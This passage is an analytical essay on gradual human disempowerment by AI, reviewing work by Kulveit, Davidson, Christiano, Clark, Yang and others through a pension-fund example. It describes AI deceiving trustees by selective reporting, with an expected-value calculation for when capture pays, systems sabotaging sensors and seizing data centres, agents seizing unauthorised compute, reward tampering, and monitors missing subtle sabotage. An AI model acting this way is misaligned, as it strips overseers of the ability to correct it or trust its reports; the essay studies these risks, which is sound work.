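Oil states also have revolutions, as Iran did in 1979. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that writers on gradual disempowerment pay too little attention to such events. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both, he says, include positive feedback, which reinforces a change, but leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change as a thermostat does. People in these scenarios see their own decline and do little about it.

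Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise than it was for the Luddites. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it. He also expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and others to resist AI because they feel it restricts them.

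He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates markets more strictly and protects workers better than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control the technology and what people say about it. A "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to happen despite all these differences.

Predictions can change what they predict. If enough customers believe a bank will fail and withdraw their money, their withdrawals can make it fail. A warning about disempowerment could instead help prevent it, because people who believe the warning may act on it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI becomes powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. That point could come before the technology people feared, and might stop that technology from arriving.

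The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. Strikes, boycotts, elections and disobedient soldiers are forms of negative feedback, and the core of their argument is that AI would disable such feedback. They also expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to suppress revolt. But Jedlička has a good point that they say little about what people might do earlier, while they still have leverage. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months, because the studios couldn't yet make television without them. The Luddites had less leverage, and the British government sent soldiers against them and made breaking machines punishable by death.

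Whether people resist in time may therefore depend on how the change feels while it is happening. In the economic model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise before they collapse. If that is right, workers will be most able to resist while their wages are still rising and they have little reason to complain. By the time wages fall, a strike may only persuade employers to automate the remaining jobs. Fear of riots could also lead governments to buy more surveillance.

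Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt broke out. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they often have before, since they have never faced machines more intelligent than people. He offers no probabilities. His argument makes a smooth, uncontested decline seem less likely, but people could lose a conflict and end up with even less influence than a slow decline would have left them.

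### Where AI would break with the trend

Some causes of gradual disempowerment are older than AI, so they don't require an AI system with goals of its own. Organisations have long pursued targets that leave out much of what people care about, and managers have long preferred staff who don't argue.

But until now, no organisation has been able to last long without the cooperation of many people. The Soviet coup depended on soldiers, and the studios depended on writers. AI would change the nature of the trend once an institution could keep running and enforce its decisions even if everyone affected refused to cooperate. A company that can replace strikers with software overnight no longer needs its workers' cooperation, though it may still need customers.

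A state could stop needing its people at different times for different things. Some oil states stopped needing most of their citizens' taxes decades ago, but they still need people to protect the rulers and run the ministries. If automated forces took over the protection, these states would provide the first evidence of how a government behaves when it needs neither taxes nor soldiers from its people. Someone might still be giving the orders, and the commenter doubts that this last person could lose control unless the AI was misaligned in the ordinary sense.

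## Does removing the last humans from decisions require misaligned AI?

The commenter's doubt amounts to a short argument:

1. What AI adds to the older drift of power towards institutions is the removal of the last people from decisions.
2. If the AI shared human goals, or accepted correction, this removal would not be both harmful and permanent.
3. The last step is therefore an alignment or corrigibility failure of the traditional type, even if it comes at the end of a long process that began without one.

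The argument depends on the second premise. An AI that shared people's goals would not use its power to harm them, and an AI that accepted correction could harm them only until somebody stopped it. Read strictly, the premise implies more than the commenter concludes, since removing humans from decisions could be both harmful and permanent only if the AI neither shared people's goals nor accepted correction. But the premise doesn't specify whose goals the AI would share or whose correction it would accept.

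A hypothetical pension fund has a million members and ten trustees, who are also members. An AI invests the money, sets the contributions and pays the pensions. Once a year the trustees approve or reject its plan, and nobody else has a say in what the fund does.

The trustees could lose that say even if they kept their seats and could still turn the AI off. GideonF (2025) argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that people could lose power permanently even if they can shut AI systems down. For example, if no person knew how to pay the pensions, turning the AI off would leave the members without an income.

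In the discussion of GideonF's work, the commenter Davidmanheim complains that writers on disempowerment rarely define the control people supposedly have now. In the most extreme sense, people have control if whatever humanity unanimously chose would happen. In weaker senses, they already lack it, because a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre turned off. Another participant replies that a large majority who really cared could get a law passed. The extreme definition is still a useful test for the fund. Its members, trustees and regulators have handed over control if they couldn't remove the AI and keep paying pensions when all of them wanted it gone, even if they could switch it off.

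### An AI that serves the fund instead of its trustees

Kulveit, replying to Davidson's notes, said his group expects institutions to have AI systems aligned with their own interests rather than with the people who nominally run them. He thinks a prime minister or chief executive is often more a servant of the organisation than its master.

The pension fund could get such an AI through an ordinary rule. Suppose the trustees may change the plan only if an actuary certifies that the change is financially sound, and the AI has taken over the actuary's job. The developer trained it to protect the fund's solvency, as the fund requested. It refuses to certify higher pensions because they would make the fund less solvent, and it refuses to certify a change to the rule for the same reason. It doesn't hide anything or disobey anyone, and it accepts correction from anyone authorised under the rules,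 but nobody who disagrees with it has that authority.

The fund would have good reasons for wanting this. Trustees have a legal duty to serve the members, and if the AI obeyed the trustees personally, a dishonest majority could use it to rob the fund. Institutions exist partly to restrain the people who run them. Kulveit sees the same difficulty in government. If a government's AI is aligned with the state in general, officials may end up rubber-stamping its decisions, but if it is aligned with the president, the country moves towards a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

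Davidson asked why the people in office would not foresee this and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with a state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Similarly, the purpose of a pension fund is to pay pensions. Another critic in the online discussion agreed that it would be dangerous to align every AI system with, say, the mission of a non-profit organisation, but expected people with power to avoid such an obvious way of losing it. This critic also pointed out that companies exist to serve their shareholders, who gain nothing from being disempowered.

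This reply is more convincing for shareholders than for trustees. Trustees don't own the money, they usually leave after a few years, and they may be sued if they overrule an expert and the fund loses money. Each might sensibly prefer to let the AI decide. An AI that serves the organisation while bypassing the people involved is therefore most plausible where nobody owns the organisation, as in pension funds, charities and ministries.

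Kulveit's historical example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but today the authority is his only in name. Another participant objected that kings lost their power through conflict rather than by gradual, quiet change. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to their predecessors. The objection seems right. The example does show that a title can outlast the power behind it by centuries, but it is weak evidence that humans could lose power altogether, because the king's power went to other people.

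### An AI that serves one person at another's expense

Suppose instead that the AI works only for the chair of the trustees. It schedules meetings for times that suit her, fills the agenda with her proposals and books the fund's analysts before anyone else can. The other nine trustees get less and less done. The AI is intent-aligned with the chair and isn't trying to hinder the others, whose plans aren't part of its task.

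Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Their world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user. Its training neither rewards nor penalises what happens to the bystander.

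The experiment measures a person's "empowerment" by how much her actions determine what happens next. This is the mutual information between her actions over the next three steps and the state of the world afterwards. In a one-step version, suppose the bystander picks one of four directions at random, and each leads to a different square. Her final square identifies the direction she picked, which is two bits of information. If the assistant has frozen her in place, she ends up on the same square whatever she picks, and her empowerment is zero. An assistant disempowers the bystander if she has less empowerment over time with it than with an assistant that acts at random.

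Yang and her co-authors gave the assistant one of two objectives. Under *goal inference*, it works out where the user is going and helps her get there. Under *empowerment maximisation*, it ignores her particular goal and tries to increase her influence over what happens next. They also varied what the assistant could do and generated 100 random layouts for each level of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

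| What the assistant can do | Goal inference | Empowerment maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 49% | 43% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 61% | 56% |
| Move any box | 58% | 31% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 96% | 27% |

The choice of objective made a very large difference for the assistant that could freeze people, but no significant difference for the two weaker assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze her to remove it. When estimating the user's future influence, the other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for her movements and had less reason to stop them. Sometimes the assistant did harm by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the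 assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

They also prove a general condition under which the bystander ends up worse off. Call an action a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's. If each trade-off reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, and the trained assistant makes η more trade-offs than the random one, the bystander loses at least ηδ. She is worse off overall if this loss exceeds her gains from the assistant's other actions. For example, if ten extra trade-offs each reduce her empowerment by at least 2, she loses at least 20, so gains of 15 elsewhere would not make up for it. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, but it focuses on how often an assistant makes trade-offs rather than on whether its surroundings offer them.

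The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander presumably does so sometimes, which makes it easier to beat and may partly explain the low 27%. The simulated bystander also can't complain, bargain or learn to keep out of the way, whereas the nine trustees could.

A possible remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang's group tried this in 106 layouts where an empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The chair would also get less from an assistant that looked after her colleagues, so she might not choose one.

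The experiment is good evidence that an AI can reduce one person's control while faithfully serving another. It doesn't show how the last person could lose control, because the user still has hers. If all ten trustees had their own such assistant, each would be a bystander to the other nine assistants, and perhaps every trustee would end up with less influence. Yang's group did not test several assistants at once, and the result would depend on how the assistants competed.

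### An AI with the right goal that works around its overseers

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even if the AI's goal were the million members' welfare itself, rather than a measure that resembles it, it could have a reason to make the trustees' vote meaningless.

Clark's derivation starts with an AI that has a goal. Let *X* be how much of the goal it expects to achieve if nobody overrides it, *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the expected loss if that happens. The AI then expects to achieve *X* − *vL*. Whatever the goal is, if *L* is positive, the AI expects to achieve more when *v* is smaller. Clark admits that this is nearly true by definition, and he credits earlier work, including theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when agents try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed.

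An override can reduce the members' welfare because overseers have motives of their own, such as fear of liability or political pressure. A trustee who is afraid of a lawsuit might insist on selling shares at the worst moment. The AI can't solve this by getting rid of the members, since its goal is their welfare. But nothing in that goal forbids it to manage the trustees, for instance by choosing which risks to report to them. Clark calls this "capture", and estimates what it would gain the AI as

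*qΔ* − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*).

Here *d* = *vL* is the expected loss from overrides, and *Δ* is the part of that loss that capture would recover. An attempt at capture succeeds with probability *q* and carries a loss of *c*. With probability *p* it provokes an intervention, which carries a loss of *d′*. Clark also subtracts the value of any help that captured overseers could no longer give.

Suppose the AI can achieve a million units of welfare, one for each member. There is a 10% chance that the trustees will override its plan, which would reduce welfare by 50,000 units, so the expected loss, *d*, is 5,000. Selective reporting has a 90% chance of recovering 4,000 of these units, but it uses up 200. There is also a 5% chance that the trustees find out and intervene, which would lose 50,000 units, or 45,000 more than *d*. The AI's expected gain from selective reporting is 3,600 − 200 − 2,250,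 or 1,150 units.

Deceiving the trustees should count against the plan because they are members too, but even destroying their welfare completely would lose only ten units. Clark concludes that a welfare goal deters capture only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that capture would recover. Here the trustees are 0.001% of the members, while capture recovers 0.115% of the goal. For advanced AI as a whole, he assumes about 20,000 overseers in companies and regulatory bodies among 8.1 billion people, or 2.5 in a million. The number of overseers is an order-of-magnitude guess, but a count ten times higher would hardly affect his conclusion.

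In this example, the risk of detection matters far more than the AI's concern for the trustees' welfare, so a good auditor would protect them better than that concern does. If the chance of getting caught rises from 5% to 10%, the expected gain of 1,150 units from reporting dishonestly becomes a loss of 1,100, and the AI does better to report honestly.

Clark's result depends on three assumptions. The most important is that the AI regards its goal and its competence as settled, so it sees no value in correction. Suppose instead that the AI thought there was a 1% chance it had made a mistake that would ruin the fund, and expected the trustees to catch any such mistake. Their veto would then save an expected 10,000 units, twice what their bad overrides cost, and the AI would have reason to keep them well informed. Clark accepts that an AI with such doubts may prefer to defer to people, and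 that nobody has established how common settled goals are in practice.

He also assumes that capture harms only the captured overseers. If living under an AI that nobody can overrule makes every member 1% worse off, the loss is 10,000 units, and capture is no longer worthwhile. The same would be true if the AI had to mislead the whole membership to influence the trustees. Finally, he assumes that the AI's goal is to increase people's total welfare. An AI that treated deceiving a trustee as forbidden, rather than as a harm to weigh against benefits, would not make this calculation.

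Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which people keep formal authority but have no real influence, and they attribute it to competition among many systems. Clark thinks a single AI without any rivals can also produce this outcome, through capture.

An AI that captures the trustees doesn't count against the second premise. It shares the members' goals, at least as far as their welfare goes, and still removes the last people from the decision. But it is power-seeking in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't accept correction and acquires influence that nobody authorised. Clark describes this kind of manipulation as a quieter form of alignment failure, so his argument supports the commenter's conclusion that the last step is an alignment or corrigibility failure. It does undermine the more comforting idea that an AI with the right goals would be safe even if nobody could correct it.

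Capture may be hard to recognise, because trustees who have good reason to trust the AI also stop using their veto. Ten years of unanimous approvals could result from either. Clark distinguishes the two by asking whether the trustees became less inclined to intervene because they saw the AI's conduct accurately or because the AI distorted their view of it. If the AI's plans become too complicated for the trustees to judge, even an honest AI can't earn informed trust, and Clark admits that his distinction is then not much use.

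### People who hand over knowingly

Suppose the AI has run the fund well for thirty years. The trustees propose to make its authority irrevocable, so that no future board can raid the fund. The AI explains accurately what the members would be giving up, and 90% of them vote in favour. From then on it refuses instructions from trustees, because the members asked it to. People already make arrangements of this kind when they set up irrevocable trusts, giving up the power to change them, often to protect the money from relatives or from their own later weakness.

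*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls problems like this "Phase 2" problems. Phase 1 is solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, people have done both but can still lose control, for instance by voluntarily giving AI more and more power.

People might give up control for worse reasons than the fund's members had. One participant in the online discussion imagines leaders who accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the AI may do as it likes. Pension funds are especially open to such deals. Members who are already seventy could trade control for higher pensions and leave the consequences to members who are twenty or not yet born. An AI that carried out this deal would be fully aligned with the people who made it.

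The second premise seems to fail here, because the AI did what its principals wanted and accepted correction until they told it not to. The handover is permanent and could be very harmful to people who never voted for it.

A bad outcome that people had every chance to prevent doesn't show that the AI failed to serve them, though a defender of the premise could argue that it does. People's wishes conflict, especially their wishes for now and for later. A pension fund member who wants a larger pension today and a secure fund in forty years may have to give up one of them. An AI that follows her instructions can leave her bitterly disappointed, but her regret wouldn't prove that it misunderstood or ignored what she wanted at the time.

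The AI could instead give more weight to wishes the members would still hold after careful thought, and refuse to make the handover irrevocable. That might well be wise, but the AI would be preserving the members' formal control by disobeying a clear instruction from 90% of them, and whoever trained it would have decided which of their wishes counted.

Some people may knowingly risk creating a misaligned AI. Their current AI might offer to build a more capable successor and warn them that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. If they accept and the successor turns out to be misaligned, it removes them, as the commenter expects. But the first AI was honest and obedient throughout, and its alignment didn't prevent the disaster.

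### How much depends on the definition?

Kulveit's answer to the claim that gradual disempowerment relies on misalignment depends on how alignment is defined. If an aligned AI is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts among those wants reasonably well, he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require neither misalignment nor power concentration. If alignment means carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, he accepts the claim.

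Under the second definition, the commenter's thesis is almost automatically true, since people who had thought carefully would presumably reject a fund run only to stay solvent, or a bargain that sacrifices the young. But this definition also makes "solving alignment" a much larger task than getting an AI to do what its developer intends. It would include deciding how the fund should treat members not yet born.

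If alignment means doing what the developer wants and approves, the thesis can be false. The AI that certifies the fund's plans and the AI that carries out the members' vote both do exactly what their developers built them to do. The first case matters more for Kulveit's argument because nobody in it chose to give up control. It is also more speculative, since it requires a whole series of trustees and regulators to leave a bad rule in place while they could still change it.

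Davidson does not rely on the broad definition. He replied that if AI did what its developer wanted and approved, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. That is a judgement about how likely disempowerment is without misalignment, so an imagined case like the pension funds can't refute it. Such a case can refute only the stronger claim that disempowerment requires an alignment failure by definition.

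The premise may be easier to defend with a more demanding idea of corrigibility. Some researchers think of a corrigible AI as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic limb, and expect this kind of corrigibility to prevent gradual disempowerment. Such an AI could not act for the fund against the trustees, because it would have no goals apart from theirs, and it would not try to manage their veto. But people can use a tool to build something that is not a tool, so the members could still vote for an irrevocable handover and have it carried out. The chair could also still use the AI against her colleagues.

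### Is handing over to aligned AI a loss?

The argument so far has assumed that a permanent loss of control should be avoided, but Davidson doubts this holds if the AI is aligned. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Matthew Barnett goes further, suggesting that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He notes that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret the aristocracy's decline during the industrial revolution.

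But the aristocracy lost power largely to people who had been shut out and who gained a say in their own lives. A handover to AI would not give a vote to anyone who lacked one. Whether it could be good in a similar way depends on what the AI would do with its power and on whether the AI's interests matter morally.

Bales mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is bad, but observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. He also distinguishes three kinds of loss. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives for themselves. *Domination* means somebody has illegitimate power over them. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's say over the course of civilisation, and it can happen without incapacitation. In the pension fund, a benevolent AI with irrevocable authority would incapacitate nobody, since the pensions would arrive on time and might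 even be larger, but the members would still have lost their say over the fund.

It is harder to decide whether the AI would also dominate the members. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who controls much of what her players do, with their consent and for their benefit, without disempowering them. The members who voted for the handover are in a similar position, except that a player can leave the team. Those who joined later never consented. Some philosophers hold that people are dominated if someone could use power over them, even if no one ever does. Clark cites Philip Pettit, who distinguishes between escaping interference because the powerful happen to like you and being more or less invulnerable to it. On this view, a member whose pension depends entirely on the AI's goodwill is unfree even if it never cuts her pension. Someone who cares only about how well people live will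 probably disagree.

Human control also has a practical value that doesn't depend on this dispute. Bales points out that many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. He is writing about AI that lacks concern for human welfare. An aligned AI would also be a safeguard, but people might be wrong that it was aligned, and after an irrevocable handover they could no longer correct the mistake.

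The fund could get most of the benefits of a good AI without taking that risk if the trustees let the AI run everything but kept a veto that they hardly ever used. The veto could do harm, since the trustees might panic in a crash or use it for their own ends. In the earlier example, such overrides lost 5,000 units on average, while a 1% chance of catching a ruinous mistake was worth 10,000. If the chance were only 0.1%, it would be worth 1,000, and the members would do better without the veto. A permanent handover is therefore justified only with great confidence that the AI has no serious flaw that the trustees could still catch.

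## What if AI is partly misaligned but does not seek power?

An AI tutor could raise every exam score in a school district and still teach children badly. The district can check scores, attendance and a survey of how much pupils enjoy the lessons. It can't easily check whether they are learning to think for themselves, so nobody trained the tutor to teach that. The tutor drills tricks that work in exams and praises pupils a little too much because praise improves the survey results. It doesn't try to run the school, and it accepts any change the district makes to it.

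The tutor is not fully intent-aligned with the district, because it tries to do well on what the district measures rather than do what the district wants. It is misaligned only in the weak sense, and it doesn't seek power. If a world full of such systems could take away people's influence, gradual disempowerment would depend on misalignment but would still differ from a slow takeover.

### A slow failure and a sudden one

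The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this middle case in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a powerful, malicious system surprising its creators, and described two other failures that he considered the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment. Both therefore assume misalignment.

He called the slow failure, which comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure, "going out with a whimper". An AI that has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make someone rich on paper than to give her real control over resources. Organisations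 already favour the easier goals, as the finance ministry did with GDP, and machine learning makes this worse by widening the search for ways to reach them.

People would correct the measures for a while. The school district could add an essay to the exam, and the tutor would learn to produce essays that examiners like. Christiano expects these corrections to become too complicated for people, who would then leave them to AI that also pursues something measurable. Police software might suppress complaints. Investors might own ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their AI advisers only convinced them that they had succeeded. Even owners would then lose influence, which competition alone does not explain. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while.

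The sudden failure, "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence would try to score well. Testing for good behaviour may not help, because it also rewards systems that only appear to behave well. Such systems would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Then, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack, they would stop cooperating. Christiano also imagined a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

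Some readers thought the post described only the slow failure, or a mild version of both failures. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that the post's wording led people to think no robot armies would seize control. He pointed to a Vox article that had summarised the slow failure as human irrelevance and had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that he had not made the ending clear, and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence.

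He conceded that the slow half of his post was "misleading". He had concentrated on it because it covers the last period in which people could still prevent the disaster, but that period might be short. He expected machines to take over by force afterwards, perhaps within about a year. The slow failure may therefore be only the first stage of a takeover, which makes it weaker evidence that disempowerment is a separate risk than people commonly assume.

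In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said he cares more about the earlier stage. His reason was that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done, and the workers could stop them from taking the work back. By then people have handed over control, even if there has been no violence.

### How a concern for appearances can end in force

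Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows AI systems whose only goal is for things to look good to people. The systems design and run factories, manage investments and plan for war. People soon can't understand the designs or the plans, so they judge them by results.

Early on, the results are sometimes fake. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy fakes the messages coming out of it. Engineers respond sensibly by penalising a system if anyone later discovers a fraud, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works for a long time, and people become healthier, happier and better educated.

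But the repairs also give all these systems the same aim of ensuring that nobody ever reports trouble. People train other AI systems as watchdogs, but these are trained to find alarming stories and always find some, and eventually nobody can tell which are true. In the end, machines sabotage the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with data showing that everything is perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

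The story therefore begins as the middle case and ends as a takeover. None of the systems seeks power for its own sake, but a system that aims for a good score has a reason to seize whatever produces the score and to keep people from correcting it. A tutoring system whose goal extended only to this week's test would have little reason to do this. But the engineers in the story gave their systems much longer-term goals to stop frauds that took months to come to light. A fix that works against small-scale cheating could thus give a system more reason to cheat on a large scale.

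Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. He thought it made alignment somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and he put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It also takes only about three years, and he found a slower version much less frightening because people would have more time to solve the problems. In 2019 he had written that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they did not, he thought they would probably avoid the crudest failures for a long time, because a plan to corrupt the sensors would usually leave early signs that a weaker AI could catch.

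### Davidson's version

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson tried to build the strongest case for the argument he was criticising. He assumed that developers had aligned AI just well enough to prevent unwanted power-seeking. He compared the result to the slow failure Christiano described, perhaps with somewhat better alignment.

The scenario depends on a crowded market. In it, about 20 companies build leading AI systems, and the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East each have their own. Hundreds of smaller firms adapt these systems for particular customers. No single company or government can decide how the world uses AI.

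This scenario also requires flawed AI to be profitable. Businesses that use it get ahead, even though it spends some of the resources it manages on things no person values. The people who profit then find reasons to think this is fine, such as that they have no right to object if an AI wants to make paperclips. Some come to believe in rights for AI, or in "successionism", the view that AI ought to succeed humanity. Others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. Sellers offer AI that flatters its users and is subtly addictive, and developers do less research into what people are losing because the findings would make them look bad. Governments also have rivals, so they adopt similar ideas to justify using AI in the economy and the military.

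Meanwhile, the share of resources that serves people shrinks. A sensible minority sees this and invests to keep some control, but they have to use the same flawed AI to keep up. They also disapprove of the AI business, so they start fewer AI companies, and those who do join in tend to change their beliefs to fit what they are doing. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them a tiny amount of value and diverts more than 99% to its own ends.

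People might not feel robbed, because if the economy had grown a thousandfold and they received 1% of it, they would still have ten times as much as they do now. Their relative disempowerment would nonetheless be enormous. Davidson finds it harder to believe that people would let the process go on until it killed them, though he can imagine it after many decades of cultural change.

He also explains why the people in charge might not stop it. Hundreds of company staff, owners and officials would have to agree, and none of them expects to die. Many would deny that anything was being lost, and some would distrust each other too much to make a deal. Agreements between countries would be hard to verify. An American AI could check a Chinese one only by inspecting all its code and training data, so China would first have to trust the American AI not to send secrets home, and the US would face the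 same problem with a Chinese inspector.

Davidson concludes that this scenario is coherent, differs from power-seeking AI, and deserves some thought, but he is less sure that it is likely. The scenario still depends on misalignment, because AI that served its users would not divert their resources to things they don't value.

Davidson doubts that culture would change so much. Radical cultural changes often happen because older people die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. One reply was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch, and that AI could put nearly everyone in that position. Davidson also expects power to be more concentrated than in his scenario, which would make agreement easier.

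He also asks why people could never agree to take back control if AI isn't seeking power. This seems to me a more serious problem for the scenario than his doubt about culture.

In Christiano's account, the AI workers could prevent people from switching them off. In Davidson's, they would presumably allow it, so only dependence on the AI and disagreement among people would stop it from happening. That is possible, as with the pension fund whose members could turn off the AI but would then have no pensions. But people would have to stay divided for decades over a problem that many of them can see.

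A co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues objected that requiring misalignment is a very weak condition, because current AI systems aren't aligned either. The objection is fair if misalignment is meant in the weak sense. Another participant pointed out that misalignment does more harm once people are economically irrelevant, because the economy can then run without keeping them alive. The two dangers would therefore compound each other.

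### Would the middle case last?

Davidson's main objection is that AI would probably not stay partly misaligned. People would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. Because people would lose influence slowly, over many years, each system would have time to do centuries' worth of thinking about the problem.

Davidson expects that AI systems aligned enough to make some progress on alignment research will produce better-aligned successors, which will do better research in turn. Systems too misaligned for that may be sabotaging the research while pretending to help, in which case the danger is power-seeking AI after all. Or they might not care about the research and do only what earns them a reward. He thinks people would probably notice this, because the systems would not be trying to hide it, but he grants that the problem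 might persist.

Shulman made much the same argument in 2019. He expected people with fairly aligned AI to use it immediately to build more aligned AI, and to undo harms such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He could also imagine AI controlling some countries and people controlling others.

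But alignment research also has parts that people can't easily check. Suppose the school district asks its AI to design a better tutor. The district can check exam scores, but those were already good. It can't check whether the new tutor teaches children to think, which was the original problem. AI that does well only on what people can check may therefore produce alignment research that looks good but isn't.

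This doesn't defeat the objection, because people can sometimes test a method even if they can't judge every result. An AI might invent a way to detect another system's hidden goals, and researchers could try it on systems in which they had planted such goals. One such advance could be enough to start the improvement Davidson describes.

Davidson himself suggests a different reply, which is that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its tasks more complicated, so that even millions of AI researchers could not finish the job. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws. Each generation of AI removes half of the flaws its successor would otherwise inherit, but the successor's greater capability and harder work add 10 new ones. The number falls from 100 to 60, then to 40 and 30, and eventually settles at about 20. In general, if each generation removes a fraction *r* of the flaws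 and adds *d* new ones, the number settles at *d*/*r*.

In this example, AI works honestly on alignment forever and the middle case still lasts. Suppose that flaws also make AI worse at alignment research, so that a system with 100 flaws can remove only 5% of them. Its successor has 105, and the number keeps growing, while a system that started with few flaws would keep them under control. Davidson's argument therefore needs either AI's help with alignment to outpace the new difficulties, or the research to fail so badly that the middle case gives way to something worse. Neither he nor his critics have estimated these rates.

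People might also not use the solutions they have. The co-author expects extreme trade-offs between safety and performance, which roughly means a large *alignment tax*, the competitive disadvantage of using aligned rather than unaligned AI. Researchers might know how to build an AI tutor that teaches children to think, but if its pupils got lower exam scores, school districts competing for pupils would keep buying the old one. More alignment research would help only if it also made the better tutor competitive.

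This reply is a stronger answer to the stability objection than the first, because it works even if the research succeeds. It depends on the tax being permanent, since companies could recover from a one-time tax. The reply also changes the argument. Davidson says the danger is then better understood as competitive pressure to hand over control to misaligned AI than as an interplay between the economy, culture and the state.

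### Evidence from existing systems

The tutor's fault resembles *reward hacking* in existing AI, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Uuk and colleagues found two independent studies with evidence of it. The evidence included models that learned simple ways to game a task and then tampered directly with their own reward, which standard countermeasures did not fully prevent. Uuk and colleagues rated this "weakly plausible" because it happened rarely and nobody had confirmed that it would arise under natural conditions.

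The countermeasures failed, which is some evidence that partial misalignment can persist. The step from gaming to tampering resembles, on a small scale, what happens in Christiano's 2021 story, which suggests that the middle case could also get worse. Neither finding is much evidence for or against Davidson's hope for rapid improvement, because people tried ordinary countermeasures without the help of millions of capable AI researchers.

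Davidson's other possibility, deliberate sabotage, requires AI that can deceive people, and would be easier if the AI knew when they were checking. Uuk and colleagues found the broadest evidence for deception, including several demonstrations of models pretending to share their trainers' goals. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. That rating depended heavily on how they scored the studies, partly because self-knowledge is hard to distinguish from memorised text. They also warn that influential studies tend to report striking results. The evidence for sabotage was therefore mixed for models up to mid-2025, and more capable models may behave differently.

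The OpenAI agents that took over a computing cluster in 2026 seized resources that nobody had authorised them to use, which is power-seeking on a small scale. Yet if Christiano is right that their ambitions were modest, their aims were as limited as Davidson's scenario requires. If limited aims often lead to such behaviour, AI that is partly misaligned but never seeks power may be rarer than the scenario assumes.

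AI agents already do most of the research work at the leading companies, so the improvement Davidson expects could begin soon. That depends partly on how well people check the work. Anthropic's staff read only a tiny fraction of the flagged transcripts. They might well catch an agent that was openly sabotaging a project, but they would find it much harder to notice one whose alignment research was slightly worse than it looked, and the monitors might never flag it.

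## Would faithful AI advisers warn people in time?

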